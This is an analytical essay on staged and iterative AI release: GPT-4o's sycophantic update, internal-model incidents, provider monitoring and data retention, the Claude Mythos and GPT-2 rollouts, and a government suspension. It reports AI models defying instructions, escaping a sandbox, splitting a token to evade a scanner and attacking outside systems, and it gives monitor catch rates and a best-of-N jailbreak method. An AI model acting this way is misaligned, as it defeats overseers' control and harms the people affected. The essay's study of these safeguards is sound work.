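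Astral Codex Ten's 2023 blog post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* argues that even a harmless chatbot does damage if its success spurs rivals and brings dangerous AI closer, because safety researchers then have less time to prepare. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had recently moved their date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which would cut that time from twenty years to eight, though the post considers this an overreaction. It also argues that a company that wanted society to adapt would release one model and wait until people had adjusted to it before releasing the next. Instead, ChatGPT, Bing chat and GPT-4 all came out within about four months.

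A defender of OpenAI could reply that a careful company should stay ahead now and use its lead to slow down later, when models are dangerous enough to be worth studying closely. Astral Codex Ten doubts that any company can keep that lead, because Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's.

Google's and Microsoft's reactions to ChatGPT are good evidence that a launch can speed up rivals' products, but weaker evidence that every launch does, because ChatGPT revealed a market that few companies had expected. Mowshowitz accepts gradual release for current models, with precautions, but points out that ChatGPT set off a race to spend on AI whether or not AI improves smoothly. OpenAI does not account for this effect in its argument. Mowshowitz thinks gradual release works only if the company also uses it to decide when to stop.

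Other critics object that the public bears the risk. An opinion piece in The Hill compares releasing AI to the public with selling a drug that has known safety problems so that people can get used to it. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024) recommends more laboratory testing before release.

Laboratory testing can't fully replace public use because it involves too few conversations to reveal rare faults quickly. Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation out of a million. A thousand employees who each have 20 conversations a day would take 50 days on average to see it once. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users has one conversation, about 1,200 of them will see it in the first week. The company can then find the fault much sooner if somebody reports it, but by then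 the model has harmed about 1,200 people.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This tendency to please is usually called sycophancy.

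OpenAI traced the sycophancy to a combination of changes. Several signals rate a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and the company had added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI weighed their impression against the good test results and launched the update.

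Within two days it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours.

The episode supports OpenAI's argument only in part. Wide release did expose the fault quickly, but testers had already sensed it, and the company would have spared the public by listening to them. Users' reactions had also misled the company twice. Their clicks helped train the model to flatter, and their approval in the A/B test helped justify the launch. A larger A/B test of the same kind would probably have given the same wrong answer, because it measured whether people liked the model, not whether it was good for them.

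OpenAI learned from public use how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. The company added sycophancy tests to its launch process and decided to treat faults such as deception, which it had previously mostly just tracked, as reasons to block a launch. In September 2026 it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over deception, which suggests that it still follows this policy.

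### What a company can learn from its own staff

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes faults that the company found without a public release. Only staff had access to the model, which could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI told it to post the results of one experiment only to Slack, the workplace chat service. The model instead followed the rules of the public benchmark it was working on, which were to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could submit them, whereas earlier models had given up at this point.

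In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, a kind of password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner didn't detect the whole token.

OpenAI paused access and turned these failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, because each step can seem harmless on its own. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored access for some staff.

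Mowshowitz calls this closed iterative deployment. He thinks companies can be bolder with it than with public release, because they have better options when something goes wrong. That seems right for agents doing technical work, since staff give them realistic tasks and can recognize a correct result. But employees using a model for their jobs are unlikely to discover how it affects a lonely or unstable person who talks to it every night. Internal use can also have effects outside the company. By the time OpenAI withdrew the GitHub submission, other participants had seen the model's technique, and several later record entries used it.

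### When users want a model back

OpenAI could reverse the April update easily because people had used it for only a few days. GPT-4o itself had been in ChatGPT for more than a year when OpenAI removed it without warning at the launch of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, some users complained that their working routines no longer functioned, and others felt they had lost a companion, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. One user wrote that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression, in a post that received 10,000 upvotes. Within three days of the launch, Sam Altman had said GPT-4o would return. He admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on had been a mistake. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reports that the model came back for paying users. According to VentureBeat,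 Altman also promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again.

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users about two weeks' notice. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) cites the company's figure that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users that month, so this could mean several hundred thousand people.

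Paying users therefore delayed the model's removal by six months. OpenAI had no urgent safety reason to remove it, and a company with evidence of serious danger would find it easier to resist a protest. Platformer recommends giving users several months to move to another model, unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm.

A model that does moderate harm to some users while many others love it is a harder case, and GPT-4o was close to that. The Decoder notes that it was known for its people-pleasing style. OpenAI had tried to reduce this trait in April, but it was probably part of what users wanted back in August, so a fault of this kind can itself make a model harder to withdraw.

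### How a provider watches its users

When a model runs on the provider's servers, every request passes through the provider's software, which can inspect it. Classifiers check requests and answers in real time and can block them. OpenAI uses such systems to stop potentially dangerous hacking tasks before they reach the model.

Checking each request separately misses attacks that consist of many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request and hopes that one gets through. If each version has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A single refused request looks unremarkable, but a provider that has stored all 300 can see what the attacker is doing.

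Stored conversations also help a provider connect accounts that belong to the same group, confirm the misuse and ban the accounts. A ban alone achieves little if the attacker can open another account, as the distillers did thousands of times. Companies publish threat reports, such as Anthropic's September 2026 report on the distillation campaigns, from which other companies and governments can learn what to look for. However, the provider decides what goes into these reports, and outsiders rarely see the conversations behind them.

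About two years after opening its API, OpenAI wrote that real customers had taught it things about misuse that it could not have learned otherwise. This is the strongest argument for public use, because testers can only imagine what criminals will try. The argument does not apply to models whose weights people can download and run themselves, because the provider cannot see how people use them.

### Thirty days of stored conversations

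Some businesses have contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider deletes their requests and the model's answers after processing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want this because strict rules govern who may see their information. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering it for its strongest models and began keeping all conversations with them for 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the first models under the rule, which Anthropic has since extended to each of their successors.

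By default, no Anthropic employee can read a stored conversation. Automated systems search for signs of harm, and a small group of approved reviewers may look at anything flagged. Anthropic records each review in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. It deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The retention rule did not affect people with ordinary subscriptions, because Anthropic was already storing their conversations.

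Businesses objected. In August OpenAI previewed its own system, Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presents it as a way to look for risks across several interactions without retaining customers' content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system produces only a narrowly defined safety signal. Customers who use it must set up storage that they control, according to OpenAI's documentation.

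Anthropic changed course the next month. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the change to pressure from business customers. Under the new plan, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer keeps the conversations in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems check recent traffic there for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must therefore find people to handle the alerts.

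The plan suits a bank worried about a stolen password, a dishonest employee or an agent that has gone wrong, because the bank wants to stop all of these. It is much weaker if the customer is misusing the model or doesn't read the warnings. Keeping each customer's data separate probably also makes it harder to notice an attacker who spreads the work across accounts stolen from several companies. These risks seem acceptable for large, well-known firms, but the plan would be a poor one for an unknown company that has only just signed up.

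The new system was not yet available in late November. In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use its Fable models without storage for their own internal work. According to Anthropic, some vetted security organisations could do the same with Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards against hacking. Classifiers still check these customers' requests in real time, but such checks miss the most sophisticated misuse, which is why Anthropic had introduced the 30-day rule. It has accepted that gap for these customers for now and is relying on its vetting of them.

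### Were products better guarded than research?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the Claude models that broke into real companies during tests ran without the safeguards on the models customers use. OpenAI and Anthropic both said afterwards that those safeguards would have helped.

OpenAI built a new test that measures how often a model attacks systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. It compared the short, general instructions it gives research models with the Codex setup, which adds instructions to stay within bounds and runs the model in Codex's own harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). OpenAI reports that the Codex setup can reduce the rate of out-of-scope attacks to less than 1% of the baseline.

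OpenAI reported the ratio between the two rates but not the rates themselves. If half of the runs included an attack under the research instructions, fewer than 0.5% would under the product's instructions, which could still mean several attacks in a thousand runs. OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary, and its statement that the rate "can drop" this far may refer to the best result. It credits the improvement to the ChatGPT setup in one passage and to the Codex setup in another.

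Even so, an improvement close to this size would mean much of the protection came from instructions and ordinary product software. OpenAI could have told the agents in its July tests to leave other systems alone and still measured their ability to exploit the assigned program. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if its instructions had explained which systems it was allowed to attack.

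OpenAI also ran its reviewing model on records of the incident and found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. OpenAI's classifiers would also have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym, but they would have interrupted an honest attempt at the exercise too.

In July 2026, Anthropic claimed that the safeguards on its generally available models "would have blocked the behaviors identified". It did not describe any test of this claim at the time. It later ran several safeguards on the records of three incidents, with the results below (Anthropic). The offline monitor checks a model's work afterwards for sabotage and recklessness.

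| Model in the incident | Classifiers against hacking | Auto mode | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flagged over 40% of turns | Would have blocked 55% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Flagged over 40% of turns | Would have blocked 66% of actions | Flagged about 1%, or about 50% when it could not see the model's reasoning |
| Unreleased research model | Flagged over 40% of turns | Would have blocked 7% of actions | Flagged the run, but probably only because the model wrote that it had caused harm |

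The classifier results support Anthropic's original claim. The classifiers flagged many turns before the models reached the internet, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session. They also reacted to the written instructions alone, which described an attack exercise. However, these were the classifiers for the Fable and Opus models sold to the public, so the results do not show how well Anthropic could stop a vetted customer's Mythos model.

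The results for auto mode are less reassuring. It blocked little of what the research model did, possibly because Anthropic had told auto mode to allow legitimate hacking exercises. A recording also can't show what a model would do after being stopped, so Anthropic restarted the models from some of the blocked actions. In a limited number of trials, Opus 4.7 generally gave up attacking the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different approach and was blocked again.

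Public products were therefore better guarded than the models being tested, largely because products refuse most hacking requests. A hacking test can't be run on a model that refuses to hack, but the developer can still leave on a monitor that watches for contact with the outside world. Anthropic found that the monitors it has since built to catch sandbox escapes would have reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents.

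### What outsiders can learn about internal models

Once a model is on sale, people outside the company can study it without permission. Researchers can run their own tests, and users can publish their conversations, which gives journalists material they could not get from a model that only employees can use. Platformer reports that The Wall Street Journal analysed 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online and found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims that users seemed to believe.

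Outsiders learn about internal models mainly from the companies that build them. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI announced that its long-running model had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. It described the model's sandbox escapes about two months later, after pausing the model, fixing the main problems and restoring staff access. Anyone could see the GitHub submission in the meantime, but they could not have learned from it that the model had broken out of a sandbox to make it.

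Invited investigators can learn much more. Anthropic has agreed to let METR examine its four incidents for eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may give it confidential information. Anthropic also published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident so others could check its analysis, and says it will start reporting regularly on how its models behave.

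But unless a law requires disclosure, the company still chooses which outsiders to admit and for how long. Outsiders also can't repeat most of the experiments. OpenAI has locked away the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so nobody outside the company can test whether the Codex setup would have restrained it. And they can't find out how many other internal models a company has, how capable those models are, or how often they misbehave without harming anyone who might report it.

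A company's own account may be incomplete even when it is honest. In its July 20, 2026 post about the long-running model, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since staff regained access. That same day, it linked its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in, which it had not known about until that week. The statement may have been accurate, since the post was about staff use of one model and the break-in came from tests. But it would have badly misled anyone who relied on it to judge how well OpenAI controlled its internal models.

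## How staged release works and how much time it buys

A staged release is meant to gain time. Between steps, the company can study the model and build safeguards, and other people can prepare. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Mythos in 2026. The value of the delay depends largely on how soon somebody else releases an equally capable model.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

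OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. The full model had 1.5 billion weights and could continue many kinds of text almost as well as a person. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. OpenAI knew that some researchers could build their own copy, but it hoped to limit how many groups did so at first and to give everyone more time to discuss the consequences.

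OpenAI worked out the plan as it went. In February it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. According to MIT Technology Review, it began calling the approach a "staged release" in May. That month it published a version with 355 million weights, followed by one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

Before releasing each larger version of GPT-2, OpenAI considered how easily people could get convincing text from it, whether anyone was misusing the versions already out, and how soon others would publish something similar. Four research institutions also studied the models. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the next one 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small gain from the last step made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model.

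A centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. Even so, after nine months the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse".

That finding does not show whether the delay helped. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, or the delay may have discouraged misuse. OpenAI could not compare the staged release with an immediate full release of the same model, and it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other developers published larger models before November. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, mainly to provide an example of a complete staged release.

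### Selling the service and keeping the weights

OpenAI published GPT-2's weights at each step, so it could not have recalled the 774-million version if criminals had started using it.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an alternative in which people use a model without ever receiving its weights. The developer limits what users can do with the model and prevents them from modifying or reverse-engineering it to remove those limits. Shevlane thinks this works best through a cloud service, because software on a user's own machine is much harder to protect. OpenAI had already done something similar in 2020, when it offered GPT-3 through an API.

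Publishing the weights also makes safety tests less informative, because people will make modified copies of the model, and testing the original reveals little about them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a downloadable Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing.

Structured access has drawbacks too. Customers depend on a supplier that can change or withdraw the model, and they cannot run it privately on their own computers. Researchers who need to examine the weights have to ask the developer for access.

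### The parts of a modern staged release

A staged release starts with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company holds a model back. The company chooses a first group of users and verifies their identities. It develops safeguards for wider use and has people try to break them. It also needs a condition for moving to the next step and a way to narrow access again if something goes wrong.

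Ideally, the company links the threshold to the condition in advance. For example, if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the safeguards must stop a certain proportion of attempts before the public gets the model. Few companies have written rules this precise. Stelling and colleagues examined the safety policies of twelve companies, and all twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. Several judged their risk relative to competitors, which could make a release acceptable because another company had already released a model carelessly.

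### Claude Mythos in 2026

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely on February 24, 2026. For the first time, the company had spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before giving it access to internal systems. Tests then showed that Mythos Preview could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available.

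Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision. The company used its own judgement to set the threshold after seeing what the model could do. It was therefore more cautious than its written rules required, but outsiders could not have used those rules to predict the decision and cannot use them to demand the same caution next time.

About 50 organisations received the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Their terms limited its use to cybersecurity. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), only organisations on an approved list could use the model through Amazon's cloud service, and Amazon contacted them. Priority went to companies that much of the internet relies on and to maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and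 reuse.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most of these partners, a single major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Every new partner first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which matters because a hacker who took over a partner's account would gain its access.

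A week later, Anthropic released the next model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 went to partners who already had Mythos Preview. When a Fable user makes a risky request in areas such as hacking or biology, classifiers block the answer and the older Claude Opus 4.8 usually replies instead. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that this did not happen in at least 95% of Fable sessions. Many of the users who were blocked probably meant no harm, since Anthropic admitted that it would block some innocent requests at first.

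After the split, Anthropic no longer had to withhold a whole model because of a few dangerous abilities. Ordinary users now seem to lose little from the split in at least some kinds of work. On a test of scientific tasks in late 2026, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 75.3%.

The weakest part of the process was the condition for general release, because Anthropic had set no public target for its safeguards to meet. On May 22 it wrote that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards to release such a model. On June 2 it still said it had "yet to develop" the necessary safeguards. On June 9 it released Fable 5, and its head of product management told Nolan that the company had become more confident in its safeguards. Anthropic had tested them extensively against attempts to get around them, and they may have been nearly finished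 a week earlier. Without a public target, though, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic chose the date because the safeguards were ready or because it wanted to keep to a schedule. It had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week before the launch.

Anthropic could still withdraw access because no customer held the weights. The US government soon ordered a suspension of both models.

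### From a list of partners to applications

Anthropic kept identity checks simple by choosing its first partners itself, but a hand-picked list cannot grow very far. In June, the company estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced hacking tools to defend themselves. Glasswing had only about 200 partners, even after adding 150.

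Anthropic has since relied more on applications. Security teams can apply to its Cyber Verification Program for advanced abilities on several models, including Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic runs a similar programme for life scientists. Sometimes Anthropic removes certain safeguards for approved applicants from a model the public already uses, rather than giving them a secret or stronger one.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme is closer to this later arrangement than to the original Glasswing list. Security professionals who verify their identity can use OpenAI's models for defensive work that the ordinary safeguards might block. OpenAI also has a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, and a project called Daybreak, which *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) mentions alongside Glasswing.

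Accepting applications gives small firms and independent researchers a chance at access that a private list does not, but it also brings in people the company knows less about. An identity check helps a company ban or report someone who misuses a model, but it can't reveal what an applicant intends to do, and it doesn't stop someone who steals an approved account. Both companies therefore need to monitor how approved users behave.

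### How much time the steps bought

Anthropic kept this class of model from the public for 63 days, from April 7 to June 9. Measuring the defenders' head start helps in judging what that delay was worth. The head start is the time between when defenders get a new ability and when attackers can freely use something similar.

Suppose a company withholds a model for *h* days and then releases it with no effective safeguards. If a competitor's equally capable, unprotected model appears *L* days after the defenders started, then:

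head start = the smaller of *h* and *L*

With *h* at 63 days and *L* at about three months, defenders get a 63-day head start. If the public version's safeguards work, attackers gain little from that version, and the head start lasts for all of *L*.

The competitors that matter most here publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated their overall lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, it matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3, the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

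The lag seems to be longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months in October. Anthropic's 63 days were about two thirds of Raschka's overall lag but only about a third of the hacking lag, which is more relevant. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months in July, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure came from short exercises in particular skills, and the seven-month figure came from simulated attacks on whole networks.

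These are averages and estimates, but for Mythos Preview it is also possible to look at what happened.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since April 7 |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 partners get Mythos Preview | 0 |
| June 2 | About 150 more organisations join | 56 |
| June 9 | The public gets Fable 5, with safeguards | 63 |
| August | Zhipu releases GLM-5.3, an open-weight model | 116 to 146 |
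| November 4 | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 211 |

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post from Anthropic, treats GLM-5.3 as the end of the head start. Like Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards.

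Barry's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 may not have fully caught up with Mythos Preview, which was not yet out in January or February, six to seven months before GLM-5.3's August release. The later date in the table is a safer upper limit. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, found that Kimi matched the newer Mythos 5 on three simulated networks.

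The defenders' head start over users of open-weight models therefore lasted between about four and seven months. The first 63 days came from delaying the public release. Fable 5's safeguards extended the lead by another 53 to 148 days, if they kept serious attackers out. The safeguards may therefore have added more time than the delay did. They also mattered more to the organisations that joined on June 2, which had only a week before the public release.

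On June 2, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have similar models within six to twelve months, but by its own account GLM-5.3 reached that level in less than three months.

The delay may also have lengthened competitors' lag, because they cannot easily distil a model they cannot use. A longer delay might therefore have extended the defenders' lead by more than the number of days added.

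### What defenders did with the time

By May 22, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and counted how many flaws reached each stage of repair (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

| Serious flaws in open-source software by May 22 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
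| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched about 14% of the flaws reported to them. If the model's unchecked estimates were as accurate as the ones people had checked, there were nearly 3,900 real flaws of this severity, and maintainers had fixed about 2% of them.

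Anthropic gives several reasons for the low number of patches. The software industry usually allows 90 days before publishing the details of a flaw, and only 45 days had passed since Glasswing began. Maintainers had also fixed some flaws without announcing the fixes. But many maintainers were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. If all 75 patches came after April 7, the remaining 455 would take another nine months at the same pace. Anthropic expected the pace to rise, but it would have to rise considerably for the patches to be finished before GLM-5.3 arrived.

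Organisations that controlled their own code moved faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Those flaws may have been less serious, but the figure suggests that many defenders needed staff to approve and install fixes more than they needed the strongest model.

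A fix protects users only once they receive it. When a project publishes a fix before sending it to users, attackers can study the change to work out the flaw. Ament and colleagues tested this with GLM-5.3 and fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered. For about $1,000 of computing, the model produced an attack that could read files on a victim's computer after the victim merely opened a web page. It worked out attacks on six recent Firefox releases. A project that publishes many fixes at once gives attackers more to study, unless it delivers them quickly.

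In October 2026, a wave of critical flaws became public, including some in the coding platform GitLab. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a report that emergency security teams were under strain and reads this as a sign that the system was working. The wave shows that many flaws were still unrepaired six months after Glasswing began, but it is poor evidence about whether the programme failed, because more flaws would also become public if defenders were looking harder.

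Anthropic's delay therefore helped mainly organisations with the staff to act on what they found. A longer delay would have helped volunteer maintainers only if they had also had more people to check and write patches. Anthropic recognised this in June, when it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

### Arguments against staged release

Giving a model to selected partners first favours large, well-connected organisations. A small software company outside Glasswing had to wait while bigger competitors used Mythos Preview to secure their products. Anthropic can reply that fixing widely shared software protects people who never get access. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw that would have let an attacker create a convincing fake website for a bank. The flaw was in wolfSSL, a security library used on billions of devices. Protecting people without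 access is a good reason to start with suppliers of shared software, but it doesn't explain why the developer should be the one to choose them.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests letting a neutral board decide who gets early access. Outside testers would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. Toh and Jain also want an independent body to set the rules for who may use the most capable systems. Either arrangement would be slower than letting the company choose, and two months leaves little time to form a committee.

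Sceptics also see marketing in announcements that a model is too dangerous to release. Some AI researchers called OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model a publicity stunt. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain.

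His complaint about the evidence was fair at the time, since outsiders could not check most of the 10,000 findings. Anthropic had a reasonable excuse for withholding details of unpatched flaws, which would help attackers. His claim about the model's ability is harder to defend, because AISI reported in July that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured. The announcement may have been both good publicity and a justified precaution.

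Leaks can end a staged release early. Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights leaked after 12 days. In March 2026, a data leak revealed the existence of Mythos before Anthropic had announced it, but the model itself did not leak. Glasswing's partners never needed the weights, so adding 150 partners did not create more copies to steal. However, the partners held lists of unrepaired flaws in major software, which a hacker might want almost as much as the weights.

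The most serious problem is that competitors do not have to wait. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that governments can no longer expect to keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious people. This is right about permanent restrictions, but a temporary one can still be worthwhile, because somebody who downloaded GLM-5.3 in August could no longer exploit a flaw for which Mozilla had delivered a fix in May.

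Competitors may also copy a precaution. In 2019, Hugging Face and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI adopted staged releases similar to OpenAI's. In October 2026, Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks and reduced it before publishing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). AISI still found the model comparable to Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks, so much of its ability remained. Anyone with the weights can also try to train the missing skill back in, and Moonshot could not stop them. This may be harder than removing a model's refusals, because the model has to relearn the skill.

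## Government review, suspension and recall of released models

Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government ordered the company to stop foreigners from using the model, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. The government has since reviewed other American models before release, under a voluntary arrangement that it has not published.

### Nineteen days offline

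Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12. The Commerce Department issued it under export-control law, which limits what technology American companies may share with foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with looser safeguards for vetted partners. It barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

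Closing the models to everyone was the only sure way for Anthropic to obey the order, which took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A consumer service usually knows a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, but none of these proves nationality. Blocking access from other countries would have shut out an American on holiday in Paris, while still admitting a French engineer in Chicago, who may have an American card and an American internet address.

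*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown at 12:25 the next morning, so shutting the models down took at most about seven hours.

Passport checks by Anthropic would have missed the many people who use Claude through other companies' products and never deal with Anthropic. Vercel, which forwards software developers' requests to various AI models, cut off Fable 5 for all its users. It told them it did not know if or when access would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need to check users' nationality. Such checks would make a similar order easier to obey, but users would have to do more than sign up to get access.

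Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore it for a set of US organisations. Anthropic already knew who these customers were, which probably made it easier to control who used the model. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to give officials earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious ways to bypass those safeguards, and set aside computing power for government tests. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

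Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Most of them probably lost less than that number suggests, because they had used the model for only three days and could still use Claude Opus 4.8. A business that had spent a year building its work around Fable 5 would have lost much more. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o after more than a year, users protested and the company restored it within days. Anthropic's customers could protest too, but the company could not legally restore Fable 5 in response.

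### The reported bypass

The order gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood from officials that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The officials had learned of it from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, essentially by asking it to read some code and fix whatever was wrong. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

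Officials had some reason to worry, because only Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities. When officials saw one small gap in those safeguards, they could not immediately tell whether it led to a larger one.

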